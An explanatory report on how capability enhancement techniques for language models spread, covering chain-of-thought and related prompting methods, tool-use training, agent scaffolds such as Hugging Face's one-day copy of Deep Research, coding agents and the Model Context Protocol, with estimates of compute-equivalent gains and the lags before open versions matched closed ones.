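# How AI capability enhancement techniques spread, and how fast

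## What are capability enhancement techniques, and how can one spread?

A capability enhancement technique is a method that makes an existing AI model more capable at far lower cost than training a new one. Examples include asking a model to write out its working before it answers, connecting it to a search engine, and giving it extra training that rewards correct solutions. Someone invents each technique first, often at a frontier developer (a company whose models are among the most capable at the time), and later other people can use it too. How this happens, and how quickly, matters to a company deciding what to publish. It also matters to any government that plans to control powerful AI by watching the few organisations rich enough to train it, because a cheap technique that many people can use can make a model more capable after inspectors have examined it.

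### From base model to agent

Everything starts from a base model: a large neural network fresh from training on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, with no further training for particular behaviour. The training task is to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of the subject, sets out the factorisation behind this. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

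$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights (often many billions of numbers), so that the network assigns high probability to the texts in the collection. To generate new text, a user runs the trained network repeatedly, adding one token each time. Running the network this way is called inference. Training is a large one-off cost. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about $50 million for the computing work, or compute, used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.

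What comes out is a machine for continuing documents. Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions.

The cheapest technique is to improve the prompt, the text that goes into the model, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A prompt may include a few solved examples, or it may ask for a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. Developers also put a system prompt before the user's text, with standing instructions about the job, the available tools and the limits.

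Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through more training, on a much smaller and more carefully chosen collection of text. When that text consists of another model's outputs, this is called distillation. Orca's developers, for example, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues judged the result roughly level with ChatGPT across a broad range of domains.

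In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, something scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI took the scores from a second model that had learned to predict which of several answers people would prefer. Reasoning reinforcement learning rewards a worked solution when it ends in a correct answer. This is a verifiable reward, meaning that an automatic check can compute it without a human judge, for example by confirming that the answer matches or that a program passes its tests. A process reward model scores each step of a solution as well as its result, which takes more preparation. One 2023 project collected 800,000 human labels on single steps to build such a model. A reasoning model's full chain of thought is called its reasoning trace, and some developers hide the trace or show only a summary.

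The remaining additions are outside the model. On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot run a program or look anything up. A scaffold, or harness, is software that provides the model with prompts, tools, memory, and a control loop that feeds results back to it. A model inside a scaffold is called an agent.

### What the additions are worth

These techniques are hard to compare because a ten-point gain on a maths test is not the same amount of progress as a ten-point gain on a trivia quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted the published results into a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. They start with the score that a model trained with compute *C* achieves using the technique, then estimate the training compute *C′* that a model without the technique would need to match it. The gain is *C′/C*. A value of 5 means that the technique improved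 the score on that test as much as using five times the training compute would have.

Their figures cover methods published up to 2023 and are now dated, but individual cases show how the gains are calculated. Toolformer was a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a translator and two other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20, and the fine-tuning took only about 0.1% of the compute used in the original training. There was no gain on translation, even though the model could use a translator. Chain-of-thought prompting improved a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM on school maths problems by more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did, a gain of about 9. It required no training,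 but the longer answers meant that each use took up to ten times as much compute. In a third method, verification, the model writes 100 candidate solutions and a fine-tuned copy picks the best. This allowed a 6-billion-parameter model to outperform a 175-billion-parameter one, a gain of more than 26, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute.

Most of the techniques in the survey had gains of more than fivefold, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave policymakers much the same summary, listing 16 methods with roughly a fivefold gain for under 1% of the compute.

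Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their individual estimates are not very reliable. They ran no experiments of their own, and people who invent a technique tend to report the tests that favour it. The largest PaLM had been trained on too little data for its size, which made it a weak baseline and made the chain-of-thought gain look larger; the gain was smaller on a later family of models. Where extra training compute barely improves performance on a test, the ratio becomes extremely large. One extrapolation for a maths-tuned model gave a gain of 1.2 million, which they doubt. For many scaffolds the measure is meaningless, because a model without the scaffold cannot do the task at any size. The order of magnitude of the gains still holds, as does the finding that the techniques were cheap.

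*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that enhancements made after initial training add about a threefold efficiency gain per year.

Adding scaffolds such as search trees, separate planners and executors, or teams of workers to strong models often helps little or makes results worse, according to *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026). The paper offers the hypothesis that "post-training ate the harness", meaning that strong models now get so much training as coding agents that they have little need for the extra structure. Weaker models can still benefit. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds written by stronger models raised the accuracy of the small GPT-5.4-mini, and by more than the scaffolds it wrote for itself. Training also doesn't always capture the full benefit of a scaffold. In the experiments of *Understanding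 the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a model trained to imitate a scaffolded model of its own size performed worse than that model, although larger students, longer chains of thought or simpler scaffolds could narrow or close the gap. Moving a scaffold's behaviour into the weights also makes it harder to copy, because an outsider may be able to read a scaffold's code but needs the weights, the training method or a great many outputs to copy trained behaviour.

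### Routes out, and how to time them

A technique can leave its developer through a paper or through open code and weights. (An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, whether or not its code and data are public.) It can get out through rumours, leaks, staff who change jobs or talk to friends, and study of the model's outputs. A technique can also spread without leaving its developer, if a second group discovers it independently.

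Techniques also spread in different forms, such as ideas, recipes and finished software. Chain-of-thought prompting can spread as an idea, because it involves little more than telling a model to reason step by step before answering. InstructGPT's training method spread as a recipe. Its paper described fine-tuning a model on about 13,000 human demonstrations, training a reward model on human comparisons, and then applying reinforcement learning against that reward model. By late 2023, Davidson and colleagues called the approach standard practice, though anyone who wanted to use it still had to collect data and run the training. AutoGPT, a scaffold that lets GPT-4 set itself sub-tasks and work through them, spread as working software that people could use without understanding it. It was released on the code-sharing site GitHub, where it was the top trending project in April 2023.

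"How fast did it spread?" therefore has several answers for the same technique, depending on where the clock stops.

- The **disclosure lag** runs from a technique's first public appearance until its method is publicly known.
- The **reproduction lag** has the same starting point and ends when a working open version exists.
- The **matching lag** runs from a closed system's release until an open one equals its score on the same test.

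For chain-of-thought prompting, the disclosure lag was zero, since the paper that introduced it also explained it. The three lags differ for o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released without publishing its method and that the open model DeepSeek-R1 later rivalled. An open model can also equal a score by some other method, such as using a better base model, so a short matching lag is weak evidence that the technique itself spread. All three lags are measured from a public event, so they exclude any months a developer spent using the technique in private.

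### Why some techniques leak more easily

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, lists the properties that affect how a technique can spread. The report covers "algorithmic insights", which are any new techniques or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include both enhancement techniques and better ways of building base models.

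| Property | What it covers | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Size and complexity | From a prompt trick that fits in a few sentences to a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines | One person can memorise or carry off a small insight |
| Access | How many employees need it for their work | More people means more chances of a leak |
| Medium and location | Code, documents, slides, weights, or somebody's head | Decides which methods of theft could work |
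| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it from the system's behaviour | The concept of a reasoning model is easy to notice, a subtle training trick nearly invisible |
| Transferability | Whether it works across model families, hardware and tasks | A widely usable insight is a more attractive target |
| Shelf life | How long before something better replaces it or others find it | The advantage may last weeks or years |

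RAND's researchers count the first four as security properties and say that transferability and shelf life concern an insight's value to an adversary. This distinction is less sharp when the question is how fast insights spread. Rivals work hardest on insights they can use, and when an insight's shelf life ends because a second group made the same discovery, the insight has spread.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's value and the amount of information needed to convey it. The attention mechanism, a central part of the transformer design behind modern language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Their judgement rests on a literature scan and consultations with 20 experts, not a count of real leaks. It fits the techniques above reasonably well, though a small insight may require a lot of resources to use. "Score each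 step" takes three words, but the 800,000 labels would have taken about 1,100 hours of work even at five seconds each. RAND's researchers make the related point that a stolen training recipe is little use to someone without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out.

### An early measurement: GPT-3

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, focuses mainly on that last point. It measured how quickly whole models spread, which makes it a useful baseline for the spread of techniques. Cottier examined GPT-3, which OpenAI had published in May 2020, and eight similar models. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but did not release the weights.

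By "diffusion" he means that some actor acquires an artefact of AI research, whether a trained model, code, a dataset or an insight. This can happen in several ways. Open publication is release by the original developers or with their permission. Replication means training a model of identical architecture from a random start and scoring within 2% of the original on the same tests. In incremental research, a group changes an existing method slightly and gets a comparable or better result. In multiple discovery, two groups reach the same result independently. He left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a part so far.

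Two intervals came out of this. A better model than GPT-3 existed after 7 months, and an equally good open one after 23.

The 7-month model was Gopher, from Google's sister company DeepMind. DeepMind developed it in December 2020 but didn't publish the paper until a year later, so the public learned of it about 19 months after GPT-3. The 23-month model was Meta's OPT-175B, which scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average over 14 tests and so only just met the standard for "equally good". Its openness was also limited, because researchers had to apply for the weights. In mid-November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, Cottier was 90% confident that no model was both clearly better than GPT-3 and free for anyone to download immediately.

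Rethink Priorities attributes most of Meta's delay to the cost of compute, and then to the shortage of people who could run training at that scale. Meta didn't lack ideas, because OpenAI had published GPT-3's architecture and training settings. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million in compute, and OPT-175B's, on better hardware, $1.7 million. The lack of open-source code delayed Meta by perhaps two weeks. Google and DeepMind had the machines and the engineers, but they weren't convinced that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful until they saw GPT-3 itself. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had not published, another group would have built a similar model about six months later, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

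An interval that wide is typical of the study, and Cottier warns that many of his figures are uncertain by a factor of ten and come from a handful of cases. He attributes the slow spread of GPT-3-like models to the combination of expensive compute and unpublished weights, and the implication does not depend on the exact figures. If compute stopped being the obstacle while the weights stayed private, he wrote, secrecy and publication habits around the insights themselves would matter more, and limiting the spread would be harder overall. Compute is already not the obstacle for anyone who has a suitable model and wants to apply a technique that costs under 1% as much as a training run.

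## How did chain-of-thought, ReAct and other prompting methods spread through open papers?

Between 2021 and early 2023, researchers published the best-known prompting methods in full, along with two closely related training methods. If low cost and openness make a technique spread fast, these methods should have spread fast.

### Working in steps before 2022

Some users got language models to work in steps before any paper named the practice. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story, had a setting that ran on GPT-3, and a few players used it for other tasks. *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, describes how one user got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers through the game. The user told the model that the answer involved two steps, had it explain each one, and prompted it again where it went wrong. The user then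 ran two instances of GPT-3, one to return the first item on the list and one to keep the running total. This mostly worked, though the model had trouble with larger sums.

The post estimated that anyone patient could reproduce the result in an hour. One reader tried, got a short reply recommending a function, and asked whether there was a tutorial. Another commenter expected the most popular examples to be those that best hid how much of the work the human was doing. In 2026 *The Atlantic* ran an article titled *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*. Users did have the idea early, but a forum post about one toy problem gave other people little reason to think it would work in general.

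Researchers were getting there by a different route. In 2017 Ling and colleagues trained a model from scratch to write out its reasoning on maths word problems, and in 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a pretrained model on a larger collection of written solutions. Both needed people to write solutions in bulk. Late in 2021 Nye and colleagues introduced scratchpads, in which a model writes down intermediate results before the final one. For an addition, the text might look like this:

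> In 57 + 68, the units add to 7 + 8 = 15, which gives 5 with 1 to carry. The tens add to 5 + 6 + 1 = 12. The answer is 125.

Scratchpads let models add numbers of up to ten digits, evaluate polynomials and predict the output of Python programs by working through them line by line. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) notes that Nye's group used scratchpads both in fine-tuning and in prompts with a few examples, mainly on programs.

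### Chain of thought

Google researchers took the idea beyond programs in January 2022. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, started from few-shot prompting, where the prompt includes a handful of solved examples, and added the working to each example. A short prompt of this kind might read:

> A bakery has 30 rolls, sells 12 and bakes 20 more. How many rolls does it have now? The bakery starts with 30 rolls. After selling 12 it has 18. It bakes 20 more, and 18 + 20 = 38. The answer is 38.
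>
> A bus carries 25 people. At the first stop 9 get off and 4 get on. How many people are on board?

A model that continues this text tends to follow the pattern, so it works out that 25 − 9 = 16 and 16 + 4 = 20 before answering. An ordinary few-shot prompt would give only the example's answer, 38, without the working.

Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand and used them on all but one of their maths tests. GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems that mostly take several steps, was the hardest test for the models. The table gives the percentage solved.

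| Model | Parameters | Who could run it in 2022 | Ordinary prompt | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | Google | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | Google | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | about 175 billion | OpenAI's customers | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Codex | undisclosed | OpenAI's customers | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | anyone, as the weights were open | 4.1 | 4.4 |
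| PaLM, smallest version | 8 billion | Google | 4.9 | 4.1 |

PaLM's 56.9 narrowly beat the previous record of 55, set by a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier that picked among its answers. The paper's first version had much thinner evidence because it tested only LaMDA, which outsiders couldn't run and which solved roughly one problem in seven with the technique. Later versions added the other models.

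Wei and colleagues varied the examples they gave LaMDA to find out why the method worked. The model solved 5.4% of GSM8K problems when the examples showed only an equation before the answer. It solved 6.4% when they showed a row of dots as long as the equation, which allows extra computation but carries no content, and 6.1% when they put the reasoning after the answer. All three scores are slightly below the ordinary prompt's 6.5%, so the steps apparently have to be in words and come before the answer.

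The wording matters less. Two other members of the team wrote their own versions of the reasoning steps, which scored 15.5% and 17.6%, and examples taken from crowd workers' solutions scored just under 13%. So someone who has only heard about the method can write a new prompt and still get most of the benefit.

Writing the prompts still takes some skill. On a toy task about whether a flipped coin is heads up, LaMDA's accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who had written the examples. When the task was to reverse a list of five items, two of the researchers couldn't write a prompt that worked at all, but a third wrote one that solved it perfectly.

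### Additions within four months

Self-consistency, from March 2022, runs the same chain-of-thought prompt many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and takes the most common final answer. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the answer at the end of attempt *i*, out of *m* attempts, the method returns

$$\hat{a}=\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if attempt *i* ended in *a* and 0 otherwise. Suppose five attempts at the bus problem end in 20, 20, 12, 20 and 38. The 12 comes from subtracting the new passengers and the 38 from adding everybody, but 20 wins the vote. Self-consistency raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.9% to 74.4%. The cost is that the model has to generate every answer many times over.

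STaR, published the same month, uses chains of thought as training data. The model attempts a collection of problems with known answers, and a program keeps only the chains that reach the right one. For the bus problem, a chain ending in 20 stays and a chain ending in 12 goes. Where the model fails, it gets the correct answer as a hint and writes a chain leading to it. The developers fine-tune the model on the surviving chains and then repeat the process. This avoids most of the expense of paying people to write solutions, although it does require the ability to train the model. (Press reports in 2024 linked STaR to Strawberry, a secret OpenAI project.)

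In May 2022 came a version with no examples at all. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added one sentence after the question:

> A bus carries 25 people. At the first stop 9 get off and 4 get on. How many people are on board? Let's think step by step.

The model is given the phrase "Let's think step by step" and writes out its reasoning. A second prompt repeats the question and the reasoning, and ends with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a bare answer. This raised text-davinci-002's score from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of multi-step word problems. Google's eight worked examples still did better, with 48.7% and 93.0%, but somebody has to write such examples, while the same five-word phrase works on many kinds of problem.

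Step-by-step prompting didn't help with everything. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, another common-sense test, the score rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but mostly because of how the prompt asked for the answer. With a different closing phrase, the model scored 54.3% without any step-by-step reasoning.

### Reasoning with tools

A chain of thought is only as good as what the model already knows, because nothing from outside can correct a false fact in the middle of it. ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, addressed this in October 2022. Its prompts contain examples that alternate between reasoning and the use of a tool:

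> Which river runs through the capital of Austria? *Thought:* I need the capital of Austria and its river. *Action:* search[Vienna]. *Observation:* Vienna, the capital of Austria, lies on the Danube. *Thought:* The river is the Danube. *Action:* finish[Danube].

In ReAct, the model writes the thoughts and the actions. After each action, the software stops the model, runs the search, pastes in the result as the observation, and lets the model continue. ReAct is therefore a very simple scaffold, consisting of a prompt and a small amount of code.

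Part of ReAct's approach was already in the chain-of-thought paper. In one test, Wei and colleagues had models turn a spoken request into a list of robot actions, and PaLM did better when it first wrote a sentence about what the user wanted (91.7% correct, against 80.8%). But it wrote the whole plan at once, without feedback. Later agents built on the ReAct loop. LATS, for example, searches through a tree of possible thoughts and actions. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 10 on the programming test HumanEval, but it used about 80 times the inference compute.

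Toolformer, published in February 2023, trained the habit of using tools into the model's weights. The model goes through ordinary text and inserts calls to tools wherever they might help, for example:

> The bus has 52 seats and 37 are taken, so [Calculator(52 − 37) → 15] 15 are free.

A program runs each call and checks whether the result makes the text that follows easier to predict. It keeps the call only if

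$$L_{\text{without}}-L_{\text{with}}\ \ge\ \tau$$

where *L* is the model's prediction error on the following tokens, without and with the tool's result, and *τ* is a chosen threshold. Fine-tuning on the text with the surviving calls teaches the model when to use a tool. Besides the wins over GPT-3, Davidson and colleagues report that Toolformer beat a 66-billion-parameter model, OPT, on question answering, although OPT had taken about seven times as much compute to train.

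### Why a paper was enough

Wei and colleagues published their chain-of-thought prompts in full in an appendix, partly because outsiders could not run LaMDA or PaLM and needed some way to check the work. OpenAI's customers used GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets programs send text to a model and receive its output. They could copy the eight examples from the appendix and try the method the same day. Google still let its researchers publish this much detail, but frontier developers later became more reluctant to allow it.

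In April and May 2022, Kojima and colleagues ran Google's eight chain-of-thought examples on text-davinci-002 through the API and got 48.7% on GSM8K, compared with 15.6% using ordinary examples. Wei and colleagues reported 46.9% and 15.6% for the same model. Within about four months of the method's publication, a team based largely at the University of Tokyo had reproduced the result on another company's model and published a simpler variant. Outsiders could use the method from the first day, so four months is an upper limit on how long it took to spread, and reflects the time needed to do a study and write it up.

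Many more research papers soon followed. The "inner monologue (AI)" directory, a reading list on the writer Gwern's website, has nearly 40 entries dated 2022 and nearly 70 dated 2023. It is one person's selection, and some entries are only loosely connected to step-by-step reasoning, but it includes work on medicine, robots, translation and law.

Some of this speed came from ties between the research teams rather than from publication. Six of the chain-of-thought paper's authors also wrote the self-consistency paper, and another, Maarten Bosma, had worked on scratchpads. Kojima's co-author Shixiang Gu was at Google, which is presumably how the team got results for PaLM. The self-consistency paper's date, March 2022, is therefore a poor measure of how fast the idea reached people with no ties to the original team. The API experiments are better evidence, since any paying customer could have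 run them.

### What programmers picked up

Researchers have a professional reason to try new methods, but programmers who build products may not bother. In *PromptSet*, Pister, Paul and colleagues (2024) studied the prompts programmers were writing. They searched GitHub for Python files that used any of four popular language-model libraries, downloaded about 93,000 of an estimated 153,000 matches, and extracted 61,448 different prompts from 20,598 projects. They last collected files on 10 January 2024, almost two years after the chain-of-thought paper.

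They then searched the prompts for phrases that suggest particular techniques, such as "step by step" and "let's think" for chain of thought. Scratchpads turned up in 170 of roughly 58,000 prompts and tool use in 168, about 0.3% each. Documents were mentioned in 1,939 prompts (3.3%), which suggests programs that answer questions about a user's files. When GPT-4 sorted a sample of 2,000 prompts by an existing catalogue of recommended techniques, many fitted none of the categories. Telling the model to play a role was common.

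These counts are too low, as Pister and colleagues expected, so they may exaggerate how long the more elaborate methods were available to everyone before many people used them. For tool use, only 168 prompts matched the search strings, yet the same files contained 1,425 tool definitions written for LangChain, one of the four libraries. LangChain turns an ordinary Python function into a tool and uses the programmer's description of it as the instructions for the model, so the prompt need not mention tools. A string search also misses anyone whose model already works through a problem without being told to.

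LangChain also changed how ReAct spread, because its ready-made ReAct agent lets programmers use the method without reading the paper or writing the loop and prompt themselves. PromptSet doesn't count ReAct prompts or record when LangChain added ReAct, but it may have counted some of these agents under other names. LangChain's ReAct template contains the label "Thought:", which was another of the search strings for chain of thought, and a variable called "agent_scratchpad", so some of the 170 scratchpads could be ReAct agents. When a library supplies the prompt, the number of prompts is a poor measure of how many people use a method.

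### The large models stayed behind

Readers could copy chain-of-thought prompting from a paper, but they needed a capable enough model to benefit from it. Wei and colleagues found that the method gave gains only at around 100 billion parameters and made most models under 10 billion worse. The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, or repeated themselves and never reached an answer. The threshold is not sharp, since the method raised the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K from 9.6% to 29.9%, but that model still made mistakes that the largest version avoided. When asked how many 6-inch pieces come from 4 feet of wire, it multiplied 4 by 6, while the 540-billion-parameter version converted the feet to inches first and got 8.

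The gains did not depend only on scale, and the same prompts worked better on some large models than on others. The common-sense examples that raised PaLM's score on StrategyQA from 68.6% to 77.8% lowered GPT-3's by half a percentage point. UL2, the open model in the table, gained almost nothing on GSM8K but rose from 34.2% to 51.4% on CommonsenseQA.

For most people, using these methods meant paying OpenAI or another company for access to a model. The most common model in PromptSet was gpt-3.5-turbo, followed by davinci-003 and GPT-4, all closed OpenAI models. This ranking overstates the closed models' share because Pister and colleagues left out the transformers library, a common way to run open ones. API access was enough to use chain of thought, self-consistency or ReAct, whereas STaR and Toolformer required a model the user could fine-tune and the computing power to do it.

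Chain-of-thought prompting was openly published and could be used with both PaLM and UL2, but it widened the gap between their scores on GSM8K. PaLM led by about 14 points with ordinary prompts and by more than 52 with chain-of-thought prompts.

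## How do agent scaffolds and tool-use designs get copied?

Papers explained the prompting methods of 2022, but many of the agents that followed were commercial products. Their developers described what the products could do but did not release the code or prompts. Outsiders built their own versions, in one case within about a day.

### The parts of a scaffold

If someone asks an agent for the cheapest ferry on each of three routes, the scaffold gives the model the question and a set of tool definitions, which are short texts giving each tool's name, purpose and inputs. A control loop then alternates between the model and the tools until there is an answer or the budget runs out. ReAct uses a simple version of this loop.

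Web pages are long, and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so the scaffold has to drop, summarise or file away old material. It may also use sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model with their own instructions. For example, one could look up each ferry route and another could combine the findings.

The choice of scaffold can affect results a great deal. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five recent models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a test whose questions require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor that used the tools, and a rater that decided whether the job was finished. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using tools, and a fresh run of the same model carried it out. With Claude Opus 4.7, the gap between the best and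 worst scaffolds on the harder questions was 28 percentage points when attempts spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and 14 points when they were counted as failures. With GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6 points. The ReAct loop also had slightly different tools, so the scaffolds' structure may not account for the whole difference.

Anyone who uses an agent can see part of its design. *Agents Go Deep*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes the sidebar in Deep Research, a web research agent that OpenAI launched in February 2025. The sidebar summarises the model's chain of thought and lists its search terms and the websites it visited. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) includes a long example in which short notes about what to look for next alternate with searches and page visits, a pattern familiar from ReAct. OpenAI has a good reason to show this, since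 people need to check a research report before they rely on it.

The sidebar doesn't show the exact instructions, the rules for trimming old material, or how OpenAI trained the model. Outsiders have to guess these unless a developer accidentally exposes them, as Anthropic did with the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code.

### Deep Research and the one-day copy

OpenAI launched Deep Research on 2 February 2025. The agent spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web and then writes a report with citations. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and code, published an open version on 4 February, after what its team called a "24-hour mission". Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) reports that the copy scored 55.15% on GAIA's public validation questions, against 67.36% for the original.

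The team could assemble the copy in a day or so because nearly all the parts already existed. The control loop came from smolagents, Hugging Face's own library. The text-only browser and the file reader came from Magentic-One, an open Microsoft agent that had scored about 46%. The idea of having the model write its actions as Python code came from a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues. The model was OpenAI's o1. Futurism quoted Aymeric Roucher, who led the project, as saying that o1 "worked well". The open copy therefore depended on a closed model from the company whose product it copied.

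Deep Research wasn't the first agent of its kind either. *Agents Go Deep* mentions earlier ones from Google and from an open project called gpt-researcher. The table shows the original's and the copy's scores, in percent, on GAIA's three difficulty levels. The copy's scores by level come from *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a technical report on another agent, and the rest come from OpenAI.

| GAIA level | Hugging Face's copy, using o1 | Previous best listed by OpenAI | Deep Research, one attempt | Deep Research, vote over 64 attempts |
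|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 67.9 | 67.9 | 74.3 | 78.7 |
| 2 | 53.5 | 67.4 | 69.1 | 73.2 |
| 3 (hardest) | 34.6 | 42.3 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| All | 55.2 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 72.6 |

The previous best was less than four points behind Deep Research, and well ahead of the copy.

In *We Have No Moat*, Zemlin (2025) listed five other open versions and argued that closed developers' lead had shrunk to 24 hours. He runs the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, and he conceded that Hugging Face's version was "not yet comparable". His estimate of 24 hours is about right for copying the visible design but too short for matching the performance.

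### Why the copy scored lower

Hugging Face attributed much of the remaining gap to its own browser, which could read only text. The team thought Deep Research probably benefited from the browser in OpenAI's Operator agent, which can work with pages as they appear on screen. That guess looks doubtful, because OpenAI announced access to a visual browser as a new feature for Deep Research in July 2025.

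The difference in training is probably more important. OpenAI said at launch that Deep Research ran on a version of the then unreleased o3, which it had trained by reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. In training, the model learned to plan a search, backtrack, and change course when it found something unexpected. Hugging Face built a scaffold around o1, which had no such training in web research. Its post described Deep Research as a framework around a model chosen from OpenAI's list, and Zemlin repeated this almost word for word. The mistake is easy to make because good searching looks much the same from outside whether it comes from the scaffold or the weights.

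The scores by level fit this explanation fairly well. The copy was 6 points behind on the easiest questions but 16 and 13 points behind on the other two levels, where an agent has to sustain a longer search. But a poor browser could produce the same pattern. Running OpenAI's specially trained model in Hugging Face's scaffold would separate the two causes, but outsiders had no direct access to that model in February 2025.

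Some details that users couldn't see made a difference larger than the whole gap. One was the format in which an agent writes its actions, which a list of searches in a sidebar doesn't reveal. Hugging Face's agent scored 55% when it wrote its actions in Python, but 33% when it wrote them in JSON, a structured format that describes one tool call at a time. A single piece of Python can do what would take 20 JSON calls, and it can store a result under a name for later use.

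The copy's memory management was also rough. Users of the public demo reported that it crashed after accumulating 419,624 tokens in one case and 709,582 in another, when the model's limit was 128,000.

Open developers took longer to match the performance of OpenAI's Deep Research than to copy its layout. In October 2025 the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, presented an open-weight model trained end to end for web research, on data that the developers generated automatically. In May 2026 *QUEST* (2026) reported a GAIA score of 80.8% for another open-weight agent, Quest-35B, and 67.4% for Deep Research. If both scores cover the same questions, the matching lag was at most 15 months, and possibly much less, since *QUEST* ranks Alibaba's earlier model first on GAIA among open agents of its size. Better base models may account for part of Quest-35B's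 score, but open developers apparently had to train models for the task, as OpenAI had. *QUEST* attributes the differences between open research agents to their training data, and says that Alibaba's single-answer questions produced an agent that is good at finding facts.

Other comparisons also found small gaps between open and closed research agents. The survey *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) concludes that open-weight agents are behind, but not significantly. In *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025) gave 60 hard browsing questions to two proprietary systems and to an open agent called Open Deep Research (several projects share that name). All three scored 0%, which reveals little about their relative strength. The researchers then raised the open agent's score to 10% with three changes. Outsiders need an agent's code to make changes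 like these.

### Devin, OpenDevin and SWE-agent

Coding agents went through a similar cycle in 2024. The start-up Cognition presented Devin as an AI software engineer that could plan a programming job, write the code and test it. OpenDevin, a volunteer project to build an open equivalent, and SWE-agent, an open agent from university researchers, followed that same year.

OpenDevin was openly an attempt to copy Devin, but SWE-agent, despite its timing, looks more like a similar product developed separately. Carlos Jimenez, who helped create SWE-agent, was also the lead author of the 2023 paper that introduced SWE-bench, a test in which agents have to fix real problems reported in software projects on GitHub. He was therefore working on automated software repair before Devin appeared.

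SWE-agent's main contribution was its agent-computer interface, meaning the commands a model can use to read and edit files and the form in which it sees the results. According to *AI4AI at Test-Time*, SWE-agent showed that this interface can substantially change how well a coding agent performs. Starace cites a similar, later result from Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little effort to get the best out of the model and 62.2% with a lot. Someone who copies only the general idea of a coding agent could easily miss such gains.

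Once a scaffold's code is public, other people can put different models into it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) did this with SWE-agent and Hugging Face's version of Deep Research in a comparison of nine models. The scaffolds needed a lot of repair work. Many agents had support for particular models written into their code, and some scaffolds failed without reporting an error. When OpenAI removed one setting from its API for o3 and o4-mini, several scaffolds stopped working.

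A scaffold may be less useful with a new model, even if it runs. In Starace's experiment, the scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater beat ReAct on the harder questions with Anthropic's models but not with Google's or OpenAI's. A company that copies a rival's design for its own model may therefore gain less than the rival did.

### The Model Context Protocol

In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, and it wanted others to copy the design. A service such as a calendar or database runs a small program, called a server, that lists the service's tools in a standard form. Any agent that supports the protocol can read the list and call the tools.

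Connecting 5 agents to 20 services could require 100 separate connectors (5 × 20) without a standard protocol. With a standard protocol, each agent and each service has to implement it only once, for a total of 25 implementations (5 + 20).

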